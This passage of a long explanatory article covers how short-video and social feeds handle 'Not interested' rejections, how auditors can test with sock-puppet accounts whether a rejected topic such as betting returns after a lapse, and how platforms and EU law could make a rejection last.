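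The participants were often unsure whether the button had worked and had theories about why it hadn't. Several believed that watching cancels a press. One found the button less effective for videos than for still posts, because they had to watch a video to the end before they knew they didn't want it. Some avoided opening posts they disliked so as not to send the wrong signal. The TikTok audit partly supports the belief that watching cancels a press. Watching didn't cancel the presses completely, but it sometimes brought a topic back once the accounts stopped pressing.

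Many also thought they had to press the button repeatedly. One guessed that five presses might be enough to banish a type of post, and another spent whole sessions rejecting one post after another to "beat the algorithm". The YouTube audit suggests that repeated rejection can work, at least on the homepage, though no study has found a number of presses that guarantees success. Others blamed the large number of similar posts, or suspected that Instagram ignored the button because the posts kept people's attention.

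Hong sees some value in letting later behaviour undo a rejection. If "Not interested" overrode everything else, people whose tastes changed would have to find the old rejection and reverse it, whereas now they can just start watching again. This suits the dance fan, but the craft viewer pressed the button because watching was so hard to resist. A feed that treats that viewer's renewed watching as a change of mind is mistaken.

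## How to test a feed for relapse

Outside auditors and the platform's own team can both test whether a feed treats a lapse as a change of mind. None of the audits described so far ran all the accounts this test requires, so the procedure below adds several to the design of the TikTok audit. The most important is the fresh-learner control, an account that starts watching the topic with no history of it. The thresholds are suggestions to adjust after a small pilot.

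*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a proposal for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, advises auditors to start from a concrete scenario that names the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequences. For relapse, the scenario might be an adult who has given up betting, watches five betting clips during a cup final, and the next day finds that betting is back to half its old share of the For You feed. An auditor who writes the scenario down in advance can't later pick whichever topic, number of lapses or measure gives the most striking result.

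### Choosing a topic and checking the classifier

A rare topic such as betting gives the cleanest test, because the fresh learner has to use the app for as long as the other accounts before it starts watching the topic, and it skips any videos on the topic until then. At the rates TikTok showed to an account with no interests, it would skip about six betting videos out of 400, but 34 cooking videos, and skipping 34 amounts to rejecting the topic. However, a lapsing account may find few videos to watch on a rare topic. Some topics also never become established in a feed, as Pecher and colleagues found with climate change, so the pilot should check that the feed will deliver the topic.

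The auditor then needs a classifier to recognise the topic. Kaplan and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues both tested their classifiers on topic videos found through search, which are probably easier to recognise than those in a feed. It is better to test on videos from the feed itself, including some from after the rejection, when the topic may be rare, because rarity changes the effect of classification errors.

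Suppose a classifier finds 90% of betting videos and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 80 of the 200 videos in a feed are about betting, it flags about 73, slightly too few. If only four are about betting after the user rejects the topic, it flags between five and six, and about a third of those are false alarms. The rejection therefore looks less effective than it was. Since the classifier flags so few videos after the rejection, a person can check them all by hand. The auditor should also check a sample of the unflagged videos to estimate how many betting videos the classifier misses.

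More information about a video doesn't always help a classifier identify its topic. Adding audio transcripts raised Pecher and colleagues' accuracy on topics by about two percentage points. Le and colleagues found that adding transcripts to written descriptions didn't help them recognise videos about mental health, and suggest that song lyrics may confuse the classifier. Their classifier also tended to label videos with an eating-disorder hashtag as mental health. A classifier that is accurate on one topic may therefore be less accurate on another.

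### Building the interest and rejecting it

To build the interest, each account can search for the topic, watch 25 videos, wait a day, and then watch every topic video that appears in its feed. Pecher and colleagues also used 25 videos and a one-day wait. The accounts should also have a second interest, such as comedy, and keep watching it throughout, as most real users would. The pilot should check that the second interest doesn't crowd out the first, as cooking did in Pecher and colleagues' audit. The test could reasonably continue only with accounts whose feeds reach a topic share of 20%.

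The length of this phase matters if the feed still uses old viewing history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real people who watched many far-right videos, then switch to the history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the recommendations beside the player within 30 to 40 videos, whether the account had first followed the far-right history for 30 videos or for 120. They lingered on the homepage, where recommendations moderated more slowly after the longer history. A test with only a short history could therefore miss lasting effects on the recommendations that long-standing users get.

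In the rejection phase, the tester presses "Not interested" on every topic video as soon as they recognise it. This phase should last for the same number of videos on every account, such as 200. On one additional account, the tester should keep watching the topic during this phase, to show how much of the decline in topic videos would have happened without a rejection.

### Splitting the accounts

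After the rejection, the auditor divides the accounts into arms, groups that follow different instructions. The accounts should be as alike as possible when they are divided. On YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues could make several accounts watch the same videos in the same order, because any account can open any video. TikTok's feed doesn't allow this. Kaplan and colleagues' copying method solves this problem for watches and skips, but they didn't show that it works for presses of "Not interested".

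Without copying, the auditor can put many accounts through the same two phases, group those that end with similar topic shares, and randomly assign the members of each group to arms. Each run then consists of one group and a fresh learner of the same age.

| Arm | What it does after the split | Compare it with | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rejecting | Presses "Not interested" on the topic | The account that never rejected | The rejection worked |
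| Only skips | Stops pressing and skips the topic | Keeps rejecting | Rebound once the presses stop |
| Resumes watching | Watches every topic video | Keeps rejecting | Relapse |
| Fresh learner | Starts watching the topic for the first time | Resumes watching | Retained memory |

Suppose that over the next 200 videos, betting makes up 4% of the feed for the account that keeps rejecting it, 9% for the one that only skips it, 25% for the one that resumes watching it and 15% for the fresh learner. The relapse is 21 percentage points, measured from the account that keeps rejecting to the one that resumes watching, but five of those points would have come back without any watching. The fresh learner reached 15% with no earlier interest in betting, so fast learning alone can explain much of the return. The ten-point gap between the fresh learner and the account that resumes watching suggests that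 the feed retained something from the earlier interest.

The account that resumed watching may have started with more betting clips in its feed than the fresh learner, and so had more chances to watch them, which could explain that gap. The auditor should therefore also compare the two accounts after each has watched the same number of betting clips, say ten. If their topic shares are equal at that point, the head start explains the gap and there is no sign of retained memory.

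The feed could also recommend the topic more readily to the fresh account, which would mean that the rejection still suppresses the topic on the other account. A feed may retain both the old interest and the rejection, and this comparison measures only their combined effect. If the two accounts get equal results, the feed may have retained neither, or the two effects may cancel out.

Skipping is still a mild rejection, so the "only skips" arm can't isolate rebound on its own. The auditor can also leave some accounts idle and then retrieve their feeds without reporting any viewing.

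### Varying the dose and the delay

To test the effect of a brief lapse, the auditor should have some accounts watch exactly one, five or 20 videos on the topic and then go back to skipping them. If the topic makes up 5% of the feed, an account will have to go through an average of 20, 100 or 400 videos to reach those numbers, unless the feed starts showing more of the topic. The last phase of the TikTok audit, at 200 videos, would be too short for an account to reach 20. The auditor could use search to find the videos instead, but watching them that way may not affect the feed in the same way. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, a second round of 25 videos found through search hardly changed the feeds.

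The delay between the rejection and the lapse should also vary, for example from a day to a month. Some accounts should stay idle during the delay, to detect rejections that expire with time. Others should keep watching their second interest, to detect rejections that newer activity pushes out of the history. A month would have been long enough to detect the end of Twitter's old 14-day filter, but not the end of the discount that followed it, which ended on day 154.

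Four arms and three doses require seven accounts per run, or 14 with two delays. An auditor with a small budget should drop the doses and the longer delay before dropping the fresh learner.

### What to report

Three measures give a fuller picture than a single total for the whole phase:

- **Topic share over time**, calculated over the latest 50 videos, for every arm.
- **Videos until half the old share returns.** If betting filled 40% of the feed before the rejection, this is the point at which ten of the latest 50 videos are about betting.
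- **The peak**, the highest share in any stretch of 50 videos.

In some accounts, the topic will not return to half its old share before the phase ends. The auditor should record these as "more than 400 videos", or however long the phase lasted, because leaving them out would make the topic seem to return faster than it does. The peak share tends to be too high by chance. An account with a steady topic share of 5% will usually have some stretch of 50 videos at about 10%. The peak is therefore informative only when compared with the peak of the account that keeps rejecting the topic.

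### How many runs it takes

The TikTok audit's test, with 200 videos per account, shows why the number of runs matters. If the account that keeps rejecting receives 10 topic videos and its twin receives 26, the test gives

z = (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.0286 = 2.80

which exceeds the 2.58 required at the 99% level. With 24 topic videos instead of 26, z is 2.51, and the audit would report no relapse even though the topic's share had risen from 5% to 12%.

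The next table shows how often one run of the test would detect a real relapse, if the topic's underlying share is 5% in the feed of the account that keeps rejecting it.

| Underlying share after resuming | Chance of detecting the relapse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 98% |

The test misses a rise from 5% to 12% about half the time, so finding no relapse in one run is weak evidence that none occurred. In the TikTok audit, ten of the 15 comparisons after "Not interested" showed no relapse, but some of those ten may have been moderate relapses that the test missed.

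About 370 videos per account would raise the chance of detecting that rise to 80%, but only if each video were an independent draw, and videos in a feed aren't. An account that happens to receive two betting clips early on will watch them and get more as a result. TikTok also loads videos in batches, goes through periods of exploration, and may have put the whole account into one of its own experiments. For any of these reasons, two accounts with identical instructions can get different feeds, and collecting more videos from the same two accounts doesn't average out those differences.

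Suppose that the underlying topic shares of identically treated accounts vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The uncertainty in the comparison of 10 with 26 videos then grows from 0.0286 to

√(0.0286² + 2 × 0.04²) = 0.063

and z falls from 2.80 to 1.26, which is nowhere near significant. The four points are invented, but a pilot with several identical accounts can measure the real figure. It may well be large. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared the hashtags in the feeds of accounts with the same settings, the overlap averaged 11% but ranged from 2% to 28%.

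The run is therefore the better unit of analysis. For each run, the auditor takes the topic share of the account that resumes watching and subtracts that of the account that keeps rejecting, then tests whether the average difference across runs is above zero. In the example, a true rise from 5% to 12% would produce differences that average seven percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Doubling the videos per account reduces that standard deviation only to 6.0, while doubling the number of runs reduces the uncertainty of the average by 29%. About 13 runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 99% confidence level.

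Five runs per topic, as in the TikTok audit, are too few for this approach unless the differences are large and consistent. If a topic had no tendency to return, it would still move in the same direction in all five runs about 6% of the time. Eight runs bring that chance below 1%. Each run should also start from a different viewing history, so the result doesn't depend on one account.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) shows that much larger audits are feasible. The team ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024 to test whether the feed responds to a user's apparent age, gender and location. They used 20 accounts in each condition for each of 14 simulated personalities, and their analysis allowed for correlation between observations from the same account.

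Their results also show the risk of making many comparisons. Of 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A relapse audit with three topics, three doses and two delays would also have 18 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance. The auditor should name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. Averages can also hide real differences, as Morosini and colleagues found effects in opposite directions for different personalities. The auditor should therefore report results for each topic, since a relapse may occur for betting but not for cooking.

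### Test accounts that don't behave like people

People watch less consistently than test accounts do. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou et al. (2024) collected 9.2 million video views from the histories of 347 TikTok users and found that users left 55% of the videos unfinished. A simple improvement is to add a test arm that watches only one topic video in three.

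A more ambitious approach is to have a language model decide how a test account responds to posts. Morosini and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of a person and had it choose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. *PersonaAct* (2026) builds its simulated users from interviews and real browsing records, and reports that they predict people's actions much better than general-purpose models do, although it tested only two personalities. Morosini and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need perfect imitation, as long as all the accounts follow the same rules and behave realistically enough for the feed to personalise. Their argument is convincing for tests of whether a feed relapses at all, but less so for estimates of how much betting content a real person would see after a lapse, because that depends on how the person responds to each clip.

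Platforms may also ban automated accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that TikTok banned five accounts toward the end of the experiments and 15 more afterward. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. Lost accounts distort the results most when the losses differ between arms. For example, if TikTok bans accounts that press "Not interested" 40 times in an hour, the remaining accounts will be those that had little to reject. The auditor should therefore report how many accounts each arm lost.

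It also helps to request each account's data afterward, to check which actions the platform recorded. When the same researchers did this, they found that likes and follows were missing for most of their accounts, although the records of watching were almost complete. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary users of the website, but actions in the mobile app appeared as expected, which is a good reason to run the test in the app.

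### Why audits are hard to repeat

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* set out to repeat earlier studies of what personalises the feed, mainly Boeker and Urman's from 2022. The work took about nine person-months over five months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and their accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. The link to another study's code no longer worked. TikTok had also changed. Adverts now made up about a quarter of the items and livestreams about a twentieth, and the structure of its web pages changed several times during the new study.

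Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the repetition, in early 2025, watching videos had the most influence. The average overlap between the feeds of identical accounts had also fallen from 35% to 10%. The researchers could not establish how much of this came from changes to TikTok's recommender, because the available videos had changed as well, some of the earlier methods had flaws, and the missing records of likes and follows may have distorted the comparison.

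The choice of measure mattered almost as much as the platform. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in the United States were several times more similar to each other than to feeds in most other countries, which makes location look decisive. By a lenient measure, location looks moderately important, because similarity was 80–90% within the United States and still around 65% across countries. If a relapse audit chooses between the total, the peak and the time to half the old share after seeing the data, its conclusion may also depend on that choice.

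An auditor can't stop a platform from changing, but can make the changes visible by publishing the code, the classifier's instructions, and a list of every video each account received, with its label and position. Le and colleagues turned off automatic updates of the TikTok app. This keeps the buttons in place during a test, but doesn't prevent changes to the recommender on TikTok's servers. Repeating a small version of the test every few months would show whether a result still holds.

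### Sock puppets, donated data and internal experiments

Automated accounts are the most practical way for an outsider to test relapse, because the auditor controls the whole history and can run the twin account that keeps rejecting the topic. They also avoid harming people, since it would be wrong to ask someone who is giving up betting to lapse for an experiment. Automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Pecher and colleagues rely on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which they believe permits using such accounts for research on systemic risks in the EU. Auditors elsewhere need to check their own legal position.

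| Method | Main strength for testing relapse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Control over the history and a matched twin | Artificial behaviour and short histories |
| Donated data | Real lapses over months or years | No twin, and some rejections are invisible |
| Internal experiments | Random assignment of real users | The platform decides what to test and publish |

Researchers could use donated data to look for people who watched a topic for months, dropped it and later returned to it. TikTok's export lists every video a user watched and when they started it, along with likes, shares and searches. But the export, as Zannettou and colleagues describe it, doesn't include presses of "Not interested", so explicit rejections would be missing. Real users also have no twin account for comparison. Donated data are more useful for making a sock-puppet test realistic, for example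 by showing how many videos people typically watch when they return to a topic.

In the strongest test, a platform would take everyone who rejects a topic and, for a random half of them, leave their earlier watches of it out of the recommender's input. Any difference in topic share between the halves would measure retained memory directly, without a fresh learner. Comparing users who lapse with users who don't would be misleading, since those who lapse probably had a stronger interest to begin with. The test should also include people who never lapse, because leaving out the earlier watches may itself affect who lapses. Outsiders rarely see such experiments, and Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. An independent auditor with access to the raw results would reduce that risk.

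Researchers can also combine methods. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their automated accounts the histories of real people, so they could keep the matched comparison without inventing a viewer. To make this feasible, they halved the viewing times and compressed several months of activity into two or three days. A relapse test could also use real histories, but it would have to run in real time, because a rejection that expires after two weeks would still be in force when such a short experiment ended.

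## How to make a rejection last

If a test shows that betting clips return to the feed, the platform can change how it handles the rejection or how it responds when the user watches one again. It makes sense to strengthen the rejection first, because she can't watch a betting clip that she isn't shown.

### Ask what the user is rejecting

When our user rejects the footballer's clip, the platform could show a short menu: this video, this creator, sports betting, or football. It would then no longer have to guess what she meant to reject. If she chooses sports betting, the platform would apply her rejection to every video with that label, including videos from accounts she has never come across.

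Users rarely press the buttons that reject a video, so each press has to achieve a lot. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*. About 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video. Of the 7,601 such users in the final analysis, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. Even the rejection of a single video didn't always last, as Kuaishou showed about 8% of these users a video they had already flagged.

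Parts of such a menu already exist. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, users who press "Not interested" can add a reason, but the main choices are that they have already watched the video or don't like it, and neither identifies a topic. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes something closer: some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to update their preferences. A platform that can label a post this way could also let users reject the label.

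The menu adds a tap at a moment when the user wants to move on, so many people would probably ignore it. Mistakes would also do more harm, because an accidental press could hide all football instead of one video, removing a large part of someone's feed without her knowing why. A visible list of active rejections, each with an undo button, would limit the damage. The audits described so far didn't test a button that asks about scope, so its benefit is still a guess.

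### Remove the topic before ranking

Ranking struggles to keep a topic out when retrieval keeps fetching hundreds of posts about it. One remedy is to move the user's vector away from the topic. In the two-number example from the first section, the user was at (0.8, 0.6) and a betting post at (0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 times the betting vector from hers gives

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168)

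and the dot product of this new vector with the betting post is zero. But a football post at (1, 0) also suffers. Its dot product with her vector drops from 0.8 to 0.22, so she loses most of her football along with the betting. Real vectors are much longer, which leaves more room to separate the two subjects, but some overlap is likely if the same people watch both.

The platform can avoid this by dropping every candidate labelled as betting and fetching other posts to fill the gap. This takes more computing, especially for a user whose history is mostly betting, because the filter may remove most of the first batch. But it keeps every clip labelled as betting out of the feed, even during a cup final.

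The labels will contain errors, however. The classifier that Kaplan and colleagues used found 79% of the cooking videos in their test sample, so a filter based on it would let through about one cooking video in five. Cooking's share of the feed would fall by less than four-fifths, because the videos that replace the blocked ones come from the same pool and include more cooking videos that the classifier misses.

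Suppose cooking makes up 45% of the candidates, the filter wrongly removes 1% of the other videos, and ranking favours neither group. Filling 200 places in the feed then takes about 313 candidates, 141 of them about cooking. The filter removes 111 of these and misses 30, so cooking still makes up 15% of the feed. The table repeats the calculation for better classifiers.

| Topic videos the filter finds | Topic share left in the feed |
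|---|---|
| 79% (cooking classifier in the TikTok audit) | 15% |
| 92% (betting classifier in the TikTok audit) | 6% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

A platform should therefore keep the ranking penalty as well, to push down the clips that the filter misses.

Engineers can also make the filter stricter, so that it removes a video even when the classifier is only moderately sure of the topic. It then catches more betting clips and wrongly removes more football. De Toni and colleagues propose letting the user set a limit on unwanted videos, from which the system works out how strict to be. It uses a method called conformal risk control, which tries different thresholds on existing data and keeps one that satisfies

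(*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

Here *n* is the number of users in the data and *R* is the average share of unwanted videos they would have received at that threshold. With 999 users and a limit of 2%, *R* can be at most 1.9%. The small margin allows for the limited sample.

This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for the average across users, and only if future users resemble those in the data. It also counts a video as unwanted only if someone flagged it, and most people flag almost nothing.

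Strict filtering can leave too few videos to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with seemingly safe videos that the user has watched before. For our user, these could include betting clips that she watched last spring but didn't flag, so the platform would have to exclude the rejected topic from the replacements too.

### Let the user choose when it ends

Someone who wants a break from betting clips until the season ends needs a shorter rejection than someone who is giving up gambling. The platform could let users reject a topic for a day, a month, or "until I change this", and show any end date in the list of active rejections.

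A temporary filter on its own can lead to a rebound when it expires. While the filter is active, our user receives no betting clips, so the system gets no new data on her interest in them. Under the updating rule from the section on renewed watching, an estimate of 0.90 is still 0.90 after a 30-day filter, and betting immediately returns to 45% of her feed. To prevent this, the platform should also lower the estimate when she rejects the topic.

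A recommender could instead ask a user, shortly before her filter on a topic ends, whether to renew it. But if she is giving up gambling, the question itself would remind her of betting. A filter with no end date avoids that, but she may forget it exists, and if her tastes change she will have to find and remove it.

### Train the model on rejections

A filter works only on videos that the platform has labelled correctly, but a model that learns from rejections can also avoid similar videos that have no label.

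Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, tried this at Google, on a short-form platform with billions of users. They changed a retrieval model, which estimates a probability *p* of recommending each item, given the user's history. Such models normally train only on items that users responded to well, by minimising −log *p*, which is smaller when *p* is higher. Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" term for items that users disliked or skipped:

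loss = − Σ *r* × log *p* − Σ *w* × log(1 − *p*)

The first sum covers the items with positive feedback, and the second covers the rejected ones. Engineers set the weights *r* and *w*. With *w* = 1, a rejected betting clip adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Training lowers the total loss, so it pushes down the probability of rejected clips.

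Keeping the ordinary loss and giving rejected items a negative weight could make training unstable. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, which reaches 1,000 when *p* is 0.001 and keeps growing as *p* approaches zero, and a large platform has so many items that nearly every probability is tiny. The slope of the new term has a size of 1/(1 − *p*), which stays close to 1 for unlikely items.

In live experiments, Wang and colleagues tested three ways of using dislikes against a model that ignored them. The table shows how each changed the rate at which people disliked items on the homepage.

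| How the model used dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| Left disliked items out of the user's history | −0.84% |
| Marked them as disliked in the history | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Marked them and trained on them | −2.44% |

Marking the dislikes was therefore not enough without also training the model on them. Repeated dislikes of the same creator, a better sign of whether a rejection holds, fell by 9.6%. The number of people viewing the homepage fell by 0.14%, a small but meaningful loss at that scale. The effects were modest partly because later stages, such as ranking, already responded to dislikes.

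By contrast, training on skips raised a measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40% and the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform by 0.61%. The platform presumably welcomed both increases, but a user who wants to spend less time there might not.

Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model reacts to a single dislike, which they call its responsiveness. A simulated user goes through 49 recommended items and then watches the 50th for a long time. In one version of the simulation the user also dislikes that item, and in the other the user doesn't. The researchers then calculate what share of the next recommendations is similar to the item, meaning from the same creator or the same content cluster:

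responsiveness = (share with dislike − share without) / share without

Responsiveness is the relative change a dislike causes in the share of next recommendations that are similar to the disliked item. If that share is 20% without the dislike and 8% with it, responsiveness is −60%. Over 2,000 simulations, marking dislikes in the user's history reduced recommendations from the disliked item's cluster by 22.7%. When the model was also trained on the dislikes, recommendations from that cluster fell by 60.8% and recommendations from the same creator fell by 64.1%.

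These reductions are much larger than those in the live experiments because the simulation tests the retrieval model alone, immediately after a dislike. They don't show whether the effect lasts. Engineers could find out by running both versions for several hundred more items, and could test for relapse by having the simulated user start watching the topic again. This would cost far less than running accounts on the live platform, but only the company could do it.

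Later research shows that a model can get better at predicting what people like without getting better at avoiding what they reject. In *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning*, Seshadri, Shashaani and Knees (2024) trained models to separate the songs people played from the ones they skipped. On Spotify data, one model's top choice was the correct next song 36% of the time, up from 20%, but it also ranked skipped songs higher than before. Most of the other models they tested this way ranked skipped songs slightly lower.

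Ivanova and colleagues trained two transformers together, one on the items each person liked and one on the items they disliked. Whether this reduces unwanted recommendations depends on the model it replaces. On data about toys, the new system put 7% of disliked items in its top ten, against 17% for a model trained on the whole history without distinguishing likes from dislikes. It also found fewer liked items, 11% instead of 13%. But compared with a model trained only on likes, it recommended slightly more disliked items on all four datasets. On the dataset of a million film ratings, the share of disliked films it recommended rose from 8.6% to 9.9%, while the share of liked films rose from 15.9% to 17.2%.

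This design may improve recommendations in general, but it isn't well suited to making one person's rejection last. When the system makes recommendations, it uses only the items that the person liked. Dislikes influence the vectors that the system learns for each item during training, but a new rejection has no effect on the user's feed until the next training run, and perhaps little effect even then.

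### Filter the feed from outside

A user can filter what she sees with software on her own device instead of waiting for the platform to act. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, uses a simulation to test whether such filtering also changes what YouTube recommends.

The experiment used 1,000 sock puppet accounts in each of 18 conditions. Each account first watched about 100 videos, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful, meaning hateful, sexual or physically dangerous. Then, in each of 30 rounds, the software collected YouTube's recommendations, changed the list, and chose a video to watch, usually from near the top. That choice became part of the account's history and influenced the next round.

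The researchers tested two changes to the list. Downranking put the videos most likely to be harmful last. Replacement swapped each video that a classifier labelled harmful for a random harmless one. The next table shows how the percentage of harmful videos on YouTube's homepage changed over the 30 rounds, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the starting history | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
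|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Li and colleagues measured YouTube's list before their software changed it, so the table shows what a user would see if she turned the filter off. Downranking left her with a better feed, but the improvement was small. Across both interventions and both parts of the site, harmful videos made up 4.16% of the final recommendations, compared with 4.70% without an intervention. Harmful videos were already below 1% of the recommendations beside a playing video. There, neither method significantly improved the change from start to finish, although downranking reduced the total over the 30 rounds.

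Li and colleagues suggest that replacement did worse because random videos confuse the recommender. Another explanation is that downranking was stricter. Replacement acted only on videos that the classifier scored at 0.8 or higher, while downranking also pushed a video with a score of 0.6 below safer ones. A fairer comparison would have applied both methods to the same videos.

For someone avoiding betting, replacement might still be better than downranking. It removes every clip that the classifier recognises, while downranking leaves them all at the bottom of the list. The simulated users rarely looked that far down, but none of them had a taste for harmful videos. A person who misses betting might scroll down to find the clips. The simulated users also never rejected anything, so the results show that filtering can steer a feed but don't show that it prevents relapse.

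A filter on the user's side has the advantage that the platform can't let it expire. But it is much easier to install in a web browser than in a phone app, and about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, according to figures that Kaplan and colleagues cite.

### What the platforms offer in late 2026

The large platforms have added several controls since June 2025. The table compares the main ones by what they cover, how strongly they act and when they end.

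| Control | What it covers | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Manage Topics | More than ten broad topics | Changes how often they appear | No stated end |
| TikTok, Smart Keyword Filters | Chosen words and similar ones | Limits matching videos | No stated end |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Any topic the user types in | Shows more or less of it | No stated end |
| Instagram, Hidden Words | Chosen words and emojis | Hides matching posts | No stated end |
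| YouTube, "Not interested" | A video | Influences recommendations | When the user clears it |
| X, Snooze Topics | Topics from a list | Hides or reduces posts | After 24 hours |
| X, muted words | Chosen words and hashtags | Removes matching posts | When the user chooses |

Instagram's typed topics come closest to the menu described above. Our user can enter "sports betting" and ask for less of it without losing football. Instagram introduced the feature for Reels in the United States in December 2025, and by June 2026 it was available worldwide, in English, for the main feed, Reels and Explore. On Explore, users can also remove an interest from the row of topics at the top of the page, but Instagram doesn't promise in its announcement that posts on that topic will stop.

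TikTok's topic controls are broader, and the company says they reduce a topic rather than block it. *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) gives sports, travel and nature as examples of topics, so a user who turns down sports to avoid betting would also see less football. TikTok's keyword filters are more precise. A user who enters "parlay" can also avoid similar words, and the app shows her which words it has added. In June 2025, TikTok planned to double the keyword limit to 200.

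Even a long list of words will miss some clips. Kaplan and colleagues chose not to identify topics by hashtag because many videos have none, and because creators use euphemisms and codes when they suspect a platform suppresses a word. If gambling promoters do the same, some clips that get past the filter will come from people deliberately avoiding it.

X has moved toward topic controls more recently. Roboin's *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics* (2026) describes a filter that X was testing in selected regions in March, with categories such as politics, sports, gaming and crypto. The categories in the company's screenshot didn't include betting. Roboin's *What is X's [Snooze Topics]?* (2026) describes Snooze Topics both as preventing posts on a topic and as reducing them, so it isn't clear whether the control is a hard filter or a soft penalty. The snooze lasts 24 hours,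 which covers a single event such as a cup final but is too short to change a habit. Muted words can last longer because X lets the user set a period for each one.

Meta's *User Control*, a list the company updated in March 2026, includes a button that snoozes suggested posts for 30 days. The button stops betting clips from accounts a user doesn't follow, but it also removes every other suggestion.

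A reset removes the old interest instead of adding a signal against it, as a rejection does. TikTok's *Control your scroll* includes "Refresh your feed" among its five suggestions to users. If a refresh really erases our user's old interest in betting, a lapse affects her feed no more than it would a newcomer's. But if the refresh also erases her rejections, she loses their protection.

YouTube users can delete videos from their watch history without losing their "Not interested" feedback, which they clear through a different menu. It makes sense for someone giving up betting to delete the betting videos and keep the rejections. Deleting videos and marking them "Not interested" each worked on its own in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, but they didn't test the two together.

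YouTube's experimental custom feed, available in English in the United States, offers limited protection against rejected topics. A user describes what she wants, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and gets a separate feed that matches. But YouTube adds what she watches there to her ordinary history, which may influence her main homepage. The description also expires after 30 days without use.

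Independent researchers have mostly tested the older buttons. Liu and colleagues and Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons and the removal of videos from the watch history, and Kaplan and colleagues tested "Not interested" on TikTok. None of these audits covered topic controls, keyword filters, snoozes or typed preferences. The companies describe what these controls should do, and an auditor could check those descriptions by repeating the procedure in the previous section with one of these controls in place of "Not interested".

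### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender controls but doesn't require a "Not interested" button or specify how long a rejection must last. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering a feed must let users switch between them easily from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A feed without profiling can't relapse, because it doesn't adapt to what our user watches, but she would have to give up personalisation on every topic to escape one topic.

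Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This provision best fits Sapiezynski's argument, in Northeastern Global News, that an unreliable button is an illegal dark pattern. A regulator would first have to establish what the platform promises the button will do. TikTok describes it as a way for people to indicate that they're "not interested" in a video, which is a much weaker commitment than removing a topic.

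Article 25 also exempts practices covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits companies from misleading consumers. If a button misleads people about what it does, that directive may apply instead. European consumer law may be the more promising route, and Sapiezynski hopes regulators will examine whether TikTok violates it.

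## How a feed should respond when a user watches again

No filter catches everything, so a user who has rejected a topic will probably come across it again and may watch it. Suppose our user has avoided betting for two months and then watches six betting clips to the end during a cup final. The feed should bring the topic back if she has changed her mind, but keep it away if she has lapsed. The viewing data can look identical in both cases, so every platform has to favour one interpretation, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. A feed that simply applies the updating rule treats her viewing as a change of mind.

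### The case for following what she watches

Tastes change, and people seldom go back to correct old settings. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave seven people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with a separate page for managing their preferences. Over ten days, they refined a preference only once in total, and one person forgot that the extension existed. If a feed counts watching as a sign of interest, it can adjust to a change in taste without the user having to remember an old rejection.

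Stated preferences can also be aspirations. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

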